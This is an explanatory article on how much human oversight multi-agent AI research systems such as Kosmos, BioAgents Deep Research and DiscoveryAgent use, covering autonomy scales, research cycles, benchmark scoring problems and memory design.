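# Human Oversight of Multi-Agent AI Research Systems: Semi-Autonomous and Fully Autonomous Operation

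## What are AI research systems, and how much can they do without a person?

An AI research system is software that carries out several steps of a scientific investigation, such as reading papers, analysing data, proposing a hypothesis and writing the report, mostly by using language models. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude are familiar products built on such models. Since 2024, several groups have released systems that go from a question to a finished report within hours, some without anyone checking the work in between. Other systems pause so that a scientist can correct or redirect them, and a few can run either way. Developers disagree about how much a scientist should be involved once a run has started.

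### Agents and the division of labour

A language model by itself answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools such as code execution or search. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model produces an action, such as a few lines of code that load a spreadsheet. The software executes the code and returns the output or error message to the model as new text, and the model then produces the next action. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that this loop lets the system break a goal into subtasks, choose tools, inspect intermediate outputs, spot errors and change its plan.

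One agent could in principle do a whole investigation, but a model works from the text in front of it, and a long investigation produces a great deal of text, most of it useless later. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) observes that important findings get lost in raw logs among failed attempts, tangents and changes of goal. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) reports that earlier research agents lost coherence after a limited number of actions. If each agent gets a narrow task and passes back only a summary, no single agent has to work from the whole history. Splitting the work also saves time, because independent tasks can run at once. The Kosmos system, from the company Edison Scientific, starts up to ten tasks in each round, and an average run involves 166 data-analysis jobs and 36 literature reviews.

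Multi-agent research systems usually divide work much as a small laboratory does. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a conventional program, plans the work, assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. A data-analysis agent receives a dataset and a question, writes and runs code, and returns numbers and plots. A literature-search agent finds and reads relevant papers, then returns a summary with citations. A novelty-checking agent searches papers, patents and clinical-trial records to see whether anyone has already reported a finding that the system has just produced. Not every system separates all these roles. Kosmos has two kinds of agent, one for data and one for literature. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) names its agents after university jobs. A "PhD" agent and a "Postdoc" agent agree on a plan, which an "ML Engineer" agent then codes.

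### One question in two modes

These systems work in research cycles, each a round of planning, carrying out tasks, interpreting results and updating the plan. The world state, a stored record of the objective, hypothesis, findings and data, carries over from one cycle to the next. At a human checkpoint, the system pauses for a person to approve, correct or redirect it. In semi-autonomous mode, the system works alone between selected human checkpoints. In fully autonomous mode, a person sets the goal and sees the result, with no human checkpoints in between.

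A Kosmos run reported by Mitchener and colleagues shows the difference. Researchers wanted to know what changes in brain chemistry might explain why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. They had measured small molecules in the brains of cooled mice, mice kept warm, and a control group. Kosmos was given the question and the measurements, and ran without interruption. It rescaled the data, compared the groups and found that the largest change was in the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. A literature agent reported that cells short of oxygen or heat tend to recycle used nucleotides, which takes less energy than making new ones. Kosmos then tested the rival explanation, that the brain was making more nucleotides from scratch, and ruled it out because it saw no strong correlations to support it. Its final report agreed closely with the researchers' own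 analysis, which they had not yet published.

One step ruled out more than the data allowed. Telling recycling apart from new production takes measurements over time, but these measurements were snapshots, so Mitchener and colleagues note that the conclusion "cannot be considered definitive". In fully autonomous mode, a scientist first sees that step in the finished report.

If the same question went to BioAgents Deep Research, the system of Weidener and colleagues, in semi-autonomous mode, the first cycle would only review the literature and produce a working hypothesis and a list of proposed tasks. At a human checkpoint, the scientist could approve the list, remove a task, upload another dataset or change the question. The system would then run alone for up to five cycles by default, pausing sooner on certain triggers, such as evidence that supports two competing conclusions. Recycling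 versus new production looks like such a case, though the system might not recognise the ambiguity and pause. If it did, a biochemist could explain that snapshots cannot distinguish between the two, and either supply better data or tell the system to drop the claim. In fully autonomous mode, the same software has a default limit of 20 cycles and stops earlier only when its planner has no further steps to propose.

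### Autonomy by degrees

Even the run without checkpoints relied on people to choose the question, collect the measurements and read the report. People also took part in the best-known demonstration of full automation, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The team submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. No person altered the ideas, code or text, but the team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking whether an idea suited the workshop and whether the code did what the idea required. The team argues that the same papers would have been produced without this selection, along with others and at greater cost. That is a fair point about how the papers were produced, but people still decided which results deserved a reader's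 time, which is ordinarily part of doing research.

Most AI research systems allow for human involvement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys 24 systems and counts 21 with at least one point where a person can enter the process. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, treats occasional human review and correction as integral even to its top level of autonomy, at which an agent works for hours or days.

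Engineers studied how to divide work between people and machines long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed that, instead of rating a system's automation as a whole, we rate it separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In a research system, literature search is gathering, statistics are analysis, choosing the next hypothesis is a decision, and running the code is action. A system can be highly automated in three of these and leave the fourth to a scientist. The paper also pointed out that automation changes what people do and does not simply reduce their work. For example, a scientist who no longer writes the analysis has to judge the one produced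 for them.

The limited evidence from real projects supports rating functions separately. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an openly released language model, reports how nine of the model's core contributors rated the autonomy of AI agents in 11 kinds of development work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which the AI plans, executes and repeats work within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never rose above level 3, at which important decisions still need human approval. Nine people rating their own project is weak evidence for a general claim, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in public statements from the largest AI developers, with the execution of research work handed over almost entirely and decisions about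 direction and release handed over least. However, AI is also taking on more decisions. By Anthropic's count, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026.

Most writers on AI research systems nevertheless want a single scale of autonomy. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) offers one with five levels, which differ in who controls, carries out and verifies the work.

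| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Human only | People lead, carry out and verify the research; software helps with local operations |
| L1 | Human-led, AI-assisted | AI helps with bounded tasks such as search, summaries and drafts; people organise the inquiry and make the judgements |
| L2 | Human-verified, AI-executed | AI writes code, runs analyses and may chain many steps together; people decide which lines to pursue and whether results hold |
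| L3 | AI-led, human-assisted | AI coordinates planning, execution, validation and revision; people supervise and handle exceptions |
| L4 | AI-autonomous | AI completes research from end to end; people keep institutional oversight and may audit afterwards |

*AutoResearch AI* puts nearly every current system at L2, including several that run from idea to finished paper with no checkpoint, because people must still check the output before anyone can rely on it. The length of the pipeline does not affect the rating. *Autonomous Research Agents* also uses a scale from L0 to L4, but it puts The AI Scientist, the system behind the workshop papers, at L4 because its results feed back into its next step. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats Google's AI co-scientist as an example of "full agentic discovery", while *AutoResearch AI* puts it at L2.

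A level therefore means little unless the reader knows what it measures. The definition that comes closest to something an outsider could count is from chemistry. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) defines a system's autonomy by the outermost feedback loop that it can reliably close without mandatory human intervention. C = 1 if the loop completes and H = 0, where H is the number of mandatory human decisions inside it; otherwise C = 0. This definition fits the distinction between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation well, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work. King insists on separating autonomy from quality, because a system confined to a narrow, fixed question may make an important discovery, while one with open-ended freedom may produce rubbish. The organisers of ICML's 2026 *AI for Science* workshop complain that without shared definitions the field cannot tell marketing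 from milestones, and the gap between L2 and L4 ratings for the same system suggests that they are right.

Some designers specify where a person can give input instead of using a scale. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that designs molecules and materials. A planner proposes objectives, another component turns them into scoring formulas, an optimiser searches for candidates that score well, and an analyser examines the results and reports problems. In co-pilot mode, scientists work with both the planner and the analyser. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only to the analyser, so they can criticise results but not set the next objectives directly. In autopilot mode, the planner and analyser both run without human input.

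The team ran all three modes on the same task, designing new antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*, with the same starting prompt. In co-pilot mode, human feedback addressed candidate molecules that would have been hard to make. In autopilot mode, the analyser itself detected that the more active molecules tended to look less like usable drugs, and the planner added an objective for how well a molecule survives in the body. In Parasuraman and his co-authors' terms, the modes differ in who does the analysis and who makes the decision, while the search for candidates is automatic in all three.

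### Where the person has stood since 2024

Automated science is older than language models. In the 2000s, King's robot scientist, Adam, chose and physically ran experiments on yeast genes, within a narrow domain that people had defined. The current line of systems begins with *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, August 2024). A person gives the system a broad research direction and a small working program, then has no involvement until it returns a finished paper with a machine-written review. In Agent Laboratory (January 2025), a person supplies the research idea itself and can choose between an autonomous mode, with no further involvement, and a co-pilot mode, which pauses after every subtask so the researcher can let the work proceed or send it back with notes.

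Google's AI co-scientist followed in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a system in which an expert states a research goal in ordinary language, specialised agents generate hypotheses, and scientists run the experiments. When the work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, Nature Asia (2026) reported that the system's developers said a scientist would always be in the loop. Kosmos, from November 2025, instead involves the scientist only at the start and end of a run. The scientist provides an objective and a dataset, and receives three or four reports up to 12 hours later.

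BioAgents Deep Research (January 2026) was in part a response to Kosmos and The AI Scientist, and lets the user choose between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous mode. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) presented DiscoveryAgent, the most recent of these systems, in November 2026. Its agents test one hypothesis at a time without interruption. Between rounds, the scientist selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis, and can first question an audit agent that takes no part in the research but reads the full record of the other agents' work. DiscoveryAgent can also run with nobody at that checkpoint. The two newest systems thus bring back the option of involving the scientist in the middle of a run, so human involvement did not decline steadily over these two years.

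### The dispute

Weidener and colleagues object to what they call batch processing, in which a system takes a request and returns a result hours later. If an early finding points to a better hypothesis, the scientist learns of it only at the end and may have to run everything again. Queen and colleagues argue that end-to-end systems leave scientists to passively review a large body of research in which they played little part, while ordinary coding agents need a person to break up and supervise every analysis. They want experts to focus on choosing hypotheses, and cite earlier studies which found that language models' ideas look more novel than human ones when first proposed, but are less feasible, lose some of that novelty when carried out, and resemble each other when generated in large numbers. If these findings hold, a system that picks its own hypotheses automates the step at which it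 is weakest, and may produce more research without producing better science.

One argument for leaving the person out is that people have time to do so little research. Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that human ingenuity, background knowledge and limited hours hold science back, and that a system which writes a paper for less than $15 can follow up ideas that nobody would otherwise get to. Exploring more ideas has some value even when many of them are mediocre. Longer runs may also produce more. Mitchener and colleagues write that the academic groups working with Kosmos reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 that they tried. Those are estimates by collaborators who knew they were judging Kosmos's work. But if they are even roughly right, a system that stops at cycle three and waits overnight for an answer loses time in which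 it could have made many more valuable findings.

The time people take limits how much faster machines can speed up AI research. Pistillo and colleagues calculate this limit using Amdahl's law. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast machines cannot speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/*h*. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. With *h* at 0.8, the limit is 1.25, so infinitely fast machines would save a fifth of the time, whereas removing the waits would make each session five times as fast. The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because an idle session uses few resources, one person can keep several going, and the figure does not measure how useful the human input was. Pistillo and colleagues also cite it as a warning that, as machines get faster, each human step will seem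 a greater obstacle, and they expect competing companies to remove those steps whether or not that is wise.

The two camps are closer in practice than the introductions to their papers suggest. Weidener and colleagues recommend fully autonomous mode for well-defined objectives, and Queen and colleagues want agents to work undisturbed while they test a hypothesis that a scientist has chosen. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether anyone can say beforehand what a right answer would look like. Some questions have a verifier, a test that easily and reliably decides whether a result is right, such as a proof checker or a held-out dataset. A system can then try thousands of things alone, and pausing for human review adds little. Queen and colleagues accept this, but reply that most scientific questions have no such test. *AutoResearch AI* finds the same divide between fields. Automation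 has gone furthest in computing and the formal sciences, where checking is quick and easy, and has been slower in laboratory biology, medicine and the social sciences, where confirming an answer may take months of experiments.

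## What happens in one research cycle?

Every research cycle in BioAgents Deep Research has the same four stages, whether or not a person reads the result. Weidener and colleagues report turnaround times of minutes, so a scientist can read one cycle's result and influence the next cycle in the same working session.

### From a question to a revised plan

The user begins by describing the research objective, any practical constraints, early hypotheses, the available datasets and the output format. The system suggests this structure for requests but accepts any other. In the first stage, it reads the uploaded files and drafts an initial plan for what literature to review and which analyses to run later on which datasets.

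In the second stage, the system runs its tasks in parallel. Each task has a goal in ordinary language, such as "identify recent advances in protein folding prediction", and a type, either literature or analysis. Analysis tasks also include a list of the datasets to use. In the third stage, the system combines the results into a hypothesis or updates the existing one. A reflection agent then assesses progress towards the objective and adds new findings and methods to the world state. In the fourth stage, the planner revises the plan and sends the user the current hypothesis with a list of concrete tasks, such as a literature search limited to clinical trials.

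In the first cycle, the system runs only the literature tasks. The initial plan already lists analyses, but the system needs a hypothesis to choose sensibly among them, and it builds its first one from published research. This order also keeps the system from fitting its first hypothesis to chance patterns in the data, and it lets a scientist review the proposed analyses before any of them run. However, a hypothesis drawn largely from published work may miss whatever is unusual about the user's data until the second cycle.

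Between cycles, the user can make changes as small as deleting one task or as large as replacing the research objective. The system then adjusts its list of tasks and continues from what it has already found. From the second cycle onwards, literature searches and data analyses run in parallel. If an analysis produces a finding that no agent has yet checked for novelty, the planner proposes novelty searches for the next cycle. A scientist who already knows that the finding isn't new can delete those searches.

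### Inside the data-analysis agent

When the plan calls for an analysis, the orchestrator gives the data-analysis agent a task description, the data files and an explanation of their contents. The agent then moves between six states, each with its own inputs and a narrow job.

| State | Main inputs | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Task, knowledge base, completed steps | Sets the next small step, or ends the analysis |
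| Code generation | Goal of the step, earlier code, latest error message | Writes or repairs code |
| Code execution | Code | Runs the code and returns its output and error messages |
| Observation | Output of the code | Lists everything in the output that might matter |
| Reflection | List of findings | Sorts findings into the knowledge base and corrects older entries |
| Answering | Outcome of the analysis | Writes the answer and selects plots, tables and data files |

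Only the planning state has access to the whole analysis. Code generation runs without the knowledge base, so the planning state has to put everything needed to write the code into the step's goal. By design, the observation state only extracts facts from the output and does not interpret the task.

If the code fails, the error message goes back to code generation, which retries up to a fixed number of times. If the last attempt also fails, the failure goes through observation back to planning, which can reformulate the step. Once planning has run out of reasonable approaches, it can end the analysis and report that it could not answer.

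The knowledge base starts empty and fills with two kinds of entry, rules and context items. Rules are instructions for treating the data, taken from documentation such as a laboratory's manual. An analysis that breaks a rule may be worthless even if the code runs. Context items are what the agent learns by working with the data. Each can be a *schema* (the data's structure, such as what a column means), a *fact* (such as a count or computed value), or a *caveat* (a problem with the data).

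An invented example shows how the states work together. A laboratory has given a drug to six mice, left six others untreated, and measured the activity of 18,000 genes in each animal's liver. The orchestrator must determine how many genes the drug makes more or less active, with a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in 20 genes on the resulting list may be a false alarm. The files are a table of gene counts, a table of sample labels and a short note from the laboratory.

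Planning sets the first step: load both tables, print their sizes and column names, and print the note. Code generation writes a few lines of Python, but execution fails because the code can't find a column called "gene". The file separates its columns with semicolons, and the code was set to split on commas. Code generation receives the error message and changes one setting, and the second attempt works.

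In the observation step, the system lists what the output contains: 18,000 rows, 13 columns of measurements for 12 mice, labels of 0 and 1, and an instruction in the note to discard the first measurement of mouse 4 and use the repeat. In the reflection step, it sorts these findings by type. The meanings of the rows (one gene each) and of the label 1 ("treated") are schema. The number of columns is a fact, the double appearance of mouse 4 is a caveat, and the instruction to use only the repeat is a rule.

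Planning now sets a second step, which is to drop the first measurement of mouse 4, compare treated with untreated mice using a standard statistical model for gene counts, and count the genes that pass the 5% threshold. The code prints 412. Reflection stores the number as a fact, planning marks the task complete, and answering reports 412 genes with a table and a plot.

The retries help only with mistakes that stop the code. If planning had left mouse 4 out of the second step, the code would still have run, but it would have counted one animal twice and printed perhaps 431. The error would be hard to catch during code generation, because 431 looks plausible and that stage never received the rule. It would be even harder for the orchestrator to catch, because it receives only the finished answer.

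### What the BixBench scores measure

Weidener and colleagues tested the data-analysis agent on BixBench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. The version they used has 54 scenarios with real biological data and 205 questions. A typical question is what percentage of the genes that behave differently in one bacterial strain also do so in another, and the agent has to carry out the whole analysis to answer it. In the open-answer format, a separate language model compares the agent's answer with an expert's and marks it right or wrong. The benchmark also has two multiple-choice formats, one of which lets the agent decline to answer by choosing "insufficient information".

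| Format | BioAgents agent | Scores it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 48.8% | K-Dense Analyst 34.4%, Kepler 33.4%, GPT-5 22.9% |
| Multiple choice with refusal | 55.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25%, GPT-4o 21% |
| Multiple choice without refusal | 64.4% | Edison Analysis 46%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, GPT-4o 33% |

The open-answer score is the most informative of the three, partly because Weidener and colleagues changed the multiple-choice procedure. In the original procedure, a second language model reads the agent's answer and the full notebook of code and results, then picks an option. The team gave the second model only the answer and the options. The choice therefore no longer depended on the state of the notebook, but they acknowledge that the score now reflects how well an answer matches an option more than whether the analysis supports it. They advise readers to treat the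 multiple-choice results as a secondary check.

Two examples in their appendix show how much the format matters. On a question about gene activity in a mutant strain, the agent answered 161 when the reference answer was 166, and got no credit in the open format. When the second model was allowed to refuse, it chose "insufficient information", but when it had to pick an answer, it chose 166 and the agent scored a point. On a question about vaccination and the severity of COVID-19, the agent had found no significant difference in any group of health workers. The second model was forced to name a group and picked the right one, so the agent scored a point for a conclusion that its own analysis contradicted.

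Guessing could account for most of the gain in the format without refusal. The questions have four options, so an agent that knew 48.8% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score about 48.8 + 51.2/4 = 61.6%, which is 2.8 points below the BioAgents agent's 64.4%.

Some questions are also ambiguous. The scenario Bix-30 uses a study of 175 microRNAs, which are small RNA molecules, in the blood of patients with an inherited muscle disease. The agent always answered correctly when a question specified which statistical corrections to apply, but it was usually wrong when asked how many microRNAs differed between patients and healthy people *before* correction. That question doesn't specify which molecules count as detected, how to handle missing values or which version of a standard test to use, and each choice can change the count. Weidener and colleagues conclude that BixBench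 may partly measure whether an agent shares the unstated habits of whoever wrote the reference answer.

Developers have an interest in explaining away their system's mistakes, but the team also reports an ambiguity that worked in its favour. Bix-60 requires an average across "all 5 trees", meaning evolutionary trees, but comes with many more than five tree files and no indication of which to use. The agent consistently gave the expected answer, although nothing in the question favours that answer over others. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they examined BixBench before running their own test. They write in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* that some reference answers depend on filtering rules or definitions that appear only in the original notebooks. Grading by matching final answers can also be too generous. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for the analysis of microscope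 images, notes in its discussion of earlier work that an agent can reach a correct answer through luck or memory.

All these scores measure a single agent. Weidener and colleagues did not benchmark the planner, the literature and novelty agents, the hypotheses or the complete cycle, because most existing benchmarks focus on data analysis. The score of 48.8% therefore measures how often this agent answers a well-formed question correctly, not whether the system asks good questions or whether five cycles produce better research than one.

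### BixBench since January 2026

In FutureHouse's original test of BixBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the open questions correctly and GPT-4o 9%. The BioAgents agent led on the benchmark when Weidener and colleagues reported its results in January 2026, but it was far behind by September. Bioinfoysis, the multi-agent system that Shao and colleagues built, had by then reached 82.4%, or 169 of 205 questions. Their comparison puts agents built on the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2 at around 70 to 73%, and the BioAgents agent at 48.8%. These systems use different models and settings, so the ranking is weak evidence about which way of dividing the work is best. With scores above 80% and some questions ambiguous, BixBench also has little room left to separate the best systems.

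*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, tests work on the scale of a whole study. Agents received the raw data, objective and methods of 20 published studies and had to reproduce 138 intermediate results, such as tables of gene activity. Specifying the methods reduces the problem with Bix-30, where agents lost points for making different but reasonable choices. A result passes if it is close enough to the published one to preserve its main biological meaning, a threshold the team set with experts' help. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 48%. An attempt at one study took an average of 6.8 hours and cost an average of $43.

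Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors may accumulate in long analyses, but that doesn't fully explain the pass rates. Averaged across models, 30% of results one step from the raw data passed, 44% of those two steps away, and 24% of those three or more steps away. Accumulating errors alone would have made the results closest to the raw data pass most often. The size of the data mattered more, with an average score of 10% on studies with over 100 gigabytes. The worst attempts were about twice as likely as the average attempt to stop too early or to repeatedly retry a failing step. A fixed limit on retries, like the one in the BioAgents agent, prevents endless repetition but doesn't improve the next approach.

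### Two other ways to divide the work

BioAgents Deep Research sends out a batch of tasks and reflects when the results are in. DiscoveryAgent instead sends one query at a time, using two loops. The outer loop selects one hypothesis for each research cycle. In the inner loop, a director agent tests that hypothesis by sending queries to a tool agent, which might write code, search the web or consult a specialised database. The director reads the tool agent's short report on each query before deciding what to ask next. This lets the director respond to every result, but it is slower than running tasks in parallel.

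In Queen and colleagues' three case studies with scientists, the director sent between 87.5% and 94.6% of its queries to the coding agent. It usually tested the hypothesis directly, then looked for other explanations and checked whether the result held up. In the study of immune cells, for example, the director found that certain highly connected genes were linked to inherited immune deficiencies unusually often. It then requested an analysis that adjusted for how active each gene was, a comparison with genes of similar connectedness, and a test that shuffled the data to see how often chance would produce the same pattern. At set intervals, a reviewer agent criticises the work, and the director takes the criticism into account in its next query.

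The inner loop ends when the director decides it has tested the hypothesis enough or runs out of queries. The outer loop then adds the findings to memory, clears the director's conversation and proposes new hypotheses. One budget limits the number of queries per hypothesis and another limits the number of hypotheses, so a user can choose to test a few hypotheses in depth or many briefly. The director's instructions confine it to the current hypothesis, which keeps it focused but means that unexpected leads have to wait for the next cycle.

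*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) takes a more rigid approach. Its system goes from an idea to a finished paper in 23 fixed stages, grouped into discovery, experimentation and writing phases. Each stage has a formal contract that specifies what information it must receive, what it must produce and what counts as acceptable. The hypothesis stage, for instance, may have to supply at least two hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The pipeline also contains research cycles of its own. After the experiments, the system decides whether to start writing, refine the experiment or abandon the approach and return to the hypothesis stage. It can refine up to ten times and change direction up to twice.

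Agents debate at two of the stages. Liu and colleagues argue that a model tends to confirm its own ideas, so they assign the agents conflicting roles. To form hypotheses, an "Innovator" suggests risky ideas, a "Pragmatist" asks whether there are enough computers and time to test them, and a "Contrarian" looks for weaknesses. Another agent combines their contributions into two to four testable hypotheses. After the experiments, an "Optimist" points out the strong findings, a "Skeptic" questions their statistical significance, and a "Methodologist" looks for problems such as data leakage (the use of test answers during development). For particle physics, the roles are instead a theorist, a phenomenologist (who works out what an experiment could observe if a theory is right), and an experimentalist.

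Removing the debates lowered the average quality of the papers from 5.62 to 4.25 on a ten-point scale, a bigger drop than removing any other single component caused. The test covered ten machine-learning topics without human involvement, and counted the best of three attempts on each. The result suggests that debate helps, but doesn't show that the conflicting roles were responsible, because removing the debates also removes several rounds of extra work on the hypotheses and results. A fairer comparison would give one agent the same amount of computation to criticise its own ideas. Liu and colleagues also ran their main comparison on a single underlying model, and debaters built on the same model are likely to miss the same problems.

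### What splitting the work gains and costs

Liu and colleagues tried other numbers of stages before settling on 23. Narrow tasks are easier to do well, but each added stage is another point where information can be lost. In a 12-stage version, a single call to the model might have to search the literature, screen the papers and extract their findings, and the poor results damaged every later stage. With more than 30 stages, the system spent too much effort reconstructing the context each stage needed.

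The best measure of that loss comes from Bioinfoysis. It keeps a structured record of each step, including the conclusion, evidence, files and uncertainty, and later agents work from this record instead of a conversation. It also checks that the result belongs to the current plan, so that no agent relies on work from an abandoned one. When Shao and colleagues removed this memory and left the rest of the system in place, accuracy on BixBench fell from 79.0% to 56.6%, a loss of 46 correct answers. They explain that a later agent might know that an earlier one had finished an analysis, but not which samples it had excluded or what exact number it had found. It might then repeat the work with different settings, open the wrong file or report an approximate value. A single agent faces a similar problem when it must summarise a history that has grown too long, so the drop can't be attributed entirely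 to splitting the work.

DiscoveryAgent's coding agent returns a brief account of what it did and found. This keeps the director focused on the science, but even a good summary can hide a mistake. In the immune-cell study, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, which put every gene whose name begins with "CD" in one family, although many are unrelated. A director that reads only about "paralogs" may have no reason to check how the code defined them. The error undermined that cycle's conclusion, and only a later audit uncovered it.

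Small errors matter more as a run gets longer. If each of *n* steps independently has a probability *p* of going wrong, and no errors are repaired, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this is 63%. Weidener and colleagues cite this figure as the fundamental challenge for autonomous systems. The formula is pessimistic because real systems do catch some errors. If checks caught and repaired nine in ten, the probability that at least one remained would fall to about 10%. Splitting the work adds hand-overs at which something can go wrong, but it also creates natural places to check.

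It is harder to establish whether dividing the labour is worthwhile, because multi-agent systems usually also have better tools, instructions and memory than the systems they are compared with. Shao and colleagues found that instructions alone can make a large difference. Without its library of written procedures for common tasks, Bioinfoysis scored 42.4% on BixBench, which was lower than its score without memory.

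The closest comparison comes from Queen and colleagues, who ran DiscoveryAgent without a scientist against a single coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal. In classifying stars whose brightness varies, DiscoveryAgent achieved an accuracy of 86.2%, averaged over the types of star, against 84.1% for the coding agent, a statistically significant difference. In predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, the two performed almost equally, with median correlations of 0.531 and 0.530 between predicted and measured effects. Neither result is conclusive, because the systems had different budgets and in some cases different models. But the single agent came close to the multi-agent system on the first task and matched it on the second, which suggests that accuracy alone does not justify splitting the work among agents.

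## How does the system keep track of what it has learned?

Each research cycle has to build on what earlier cycles found. The simplest way to do this is to give the model the entire conversation so far, including every plan, program, output and error message. This is often enough for a short analysis but fails over a long investigation.

### Why a model can't just reread everything

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Mitchener and colleagues report that an average Kosmos run reads 1,500 full papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. At 8,000 words each, the papers alone come to 12 million words, far more than most models accept. Even a single round of DiscoveryAgent, which tests one hypothesis, can overflow the window when its tools return a lot of text, according to Queen and colleagues.

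Cost becomes a problem sooner. The software resends the history to the model at every step, so if each step adds *k* words, the model processes about *kn*²/2 words over *n* steps. Doubling the number of steps quadruples that total, although providers can reuse some of the computation.

A long conversation history is also hard to use, even when it fits in the context window. It buries findings among failed attempts and doesn't separate current conclusions from abandoned ones. The hypothesis from cycle 1 appears in the same text as the one that replaced it in cycle 4, and the model has to infer each time which one is current.

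Long-running systems tend to keep two records. The trace is the full record of what the agents did: prompts, code, outputs, searches and intermediate reports. A language model usually selects what goes from the trace into the much shorter world state, so later cycles depend on how well it summarises.

### BioAgents: a form with fixed fields

In BioAgents Deep Research, the world state works like a form that the agents fill in. Weidener and colleagues list its contents as the objective, hypothesis, discoveries, methods, key insights and datasets. BioAgents' *State Management*, a page of documentation for the open-source code, reproduces the definition of the stored fields. These are the main ones:

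| Field | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The original question, a slowly changing overall direction and the aim of the current cycle | Main program and reflection agent |
| Current hypothesis | One text with citations | Hypothesis agent |
| Key insights | A list of short statements | Reflection agent |
| Methodology | One text | Reflection agent |
| Discoveries | A list of claims with their evidence | Discovery agent |
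| Datasets | File names, descriptions and previews | File-upload agent |
| Plan | Every task run so far, with its output | Main program |
| Suggested next steps | Tasks for the next cycle | Main program, from the planner's proposals |

The discoveries have the most structure. BioAgents' *Deep Research*, a guide in the same documentation, shows that each has a title, a claim, a summary, a note on novelty, links to plots and a list of evidence. Each piece of evidence includes the name of the task that produced it (such as "ana-2", an analysis in the second cycle) and an explanation of how the result supports the claim. It can also include the job number from the service that ran the task.

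An insight is only a line of text, such as "Autophagy genes show coordinated upregulation", with no task, sample size or degree of confidence attached. The planner reads both insights and discoveries when it chooses the next tasks, so an unsupported insight can influence the research as much as a documented discovery.

Each cycle also overwrites these fields. The reflection agent replaces the old list of insights with a new one, and the sample code that BioAgents gives for the discovery agent replaces the list of discoveries in the same way. An older entry survives only if the model writes it out again. If each rewrite preserves a particular caveat with probability *q*, the caveat survives *n* rewrites with probability *q*ⁿ. With an illustrative *q* of 0.95, it has a 36% chance of surviving the 20 cycles of fully autonomous mode, so repeated rewriting is risky even when each rewrite is quite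 good.

The plan field keeps the output of every task, so a caveat dropped from the insights may still be found there. However, the documented form has no place for earlier versions of an entry or for hypotheses that the system has rejected. Negative results don't fit easily either, because a claim counts as a discovery only if it rests on data analysis, includes specific figures, and is either new or a validation of the hypothesis.

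Several tasks can finish at once, and if each saved its own copy of the form, the last to finish could erase the others' entries. The software prevents this by queuing the saves. Most agents also return their results to the main program instead of editing the form themselves. These precautions protect entries from accidental deletion but don't detect contradictions between them. The BixBench scores don't show how much the world state contributes.

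### Kosmos: one model for 200 agent runs

Kosmos has more work to combine, with about 200 separate agent runs of data analysis and literature review. Mitchener and colleagues call the structured world model that connects these runs the system's core advance. After each batch of tasks, Kosmos adds summaries of the results to the world model, then queries it to propose the next tasks. This lets a literature agent follow up a pattern that a data agent found several cycles earlier, without reading any of the code behind it.

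Robin, an earlier system from the developers of Kosmos, had only limited sharing between its agents. Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos runs for eight times as many iterations as earlier systems, and they credit its way of managing context. That is plausible, but the earlier systems also had different agents and aims, so the comparison doesn't show how much the world model contributed. The description of the architecture covers the world model's inputs and outputs, but not the format of an entry or how Kosmos reconciles conflicting summaries. Since Kosmos is not open source, outsiders can't check the code for these details as they can with BioAgents.

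### DiscoveryAgent: separate memories for findings and code

DiscoveryAgent has two memories because its agents need different things. The director, which tests hypotheses, needs the research findings, while the coding agent needs information about existing code.

The *empirical memory* is a written report of the findings. The director and the hypothesis-generating agent receive it at the start of each round, and three agents revise it after every round. An integrator merges the new results with the old report and tries to keep every data point and technical detail. An analyser marks passages that could be shorter, rates the risk of losing detail from each as low, medium or high, and lists what must stay. A refiner then makes only the low-risk cuts. Queen and colleagues adapted this division of work from an earlier system called ACE because they think a single agent doing all three jobs tends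 to drop details and overgeneralise.

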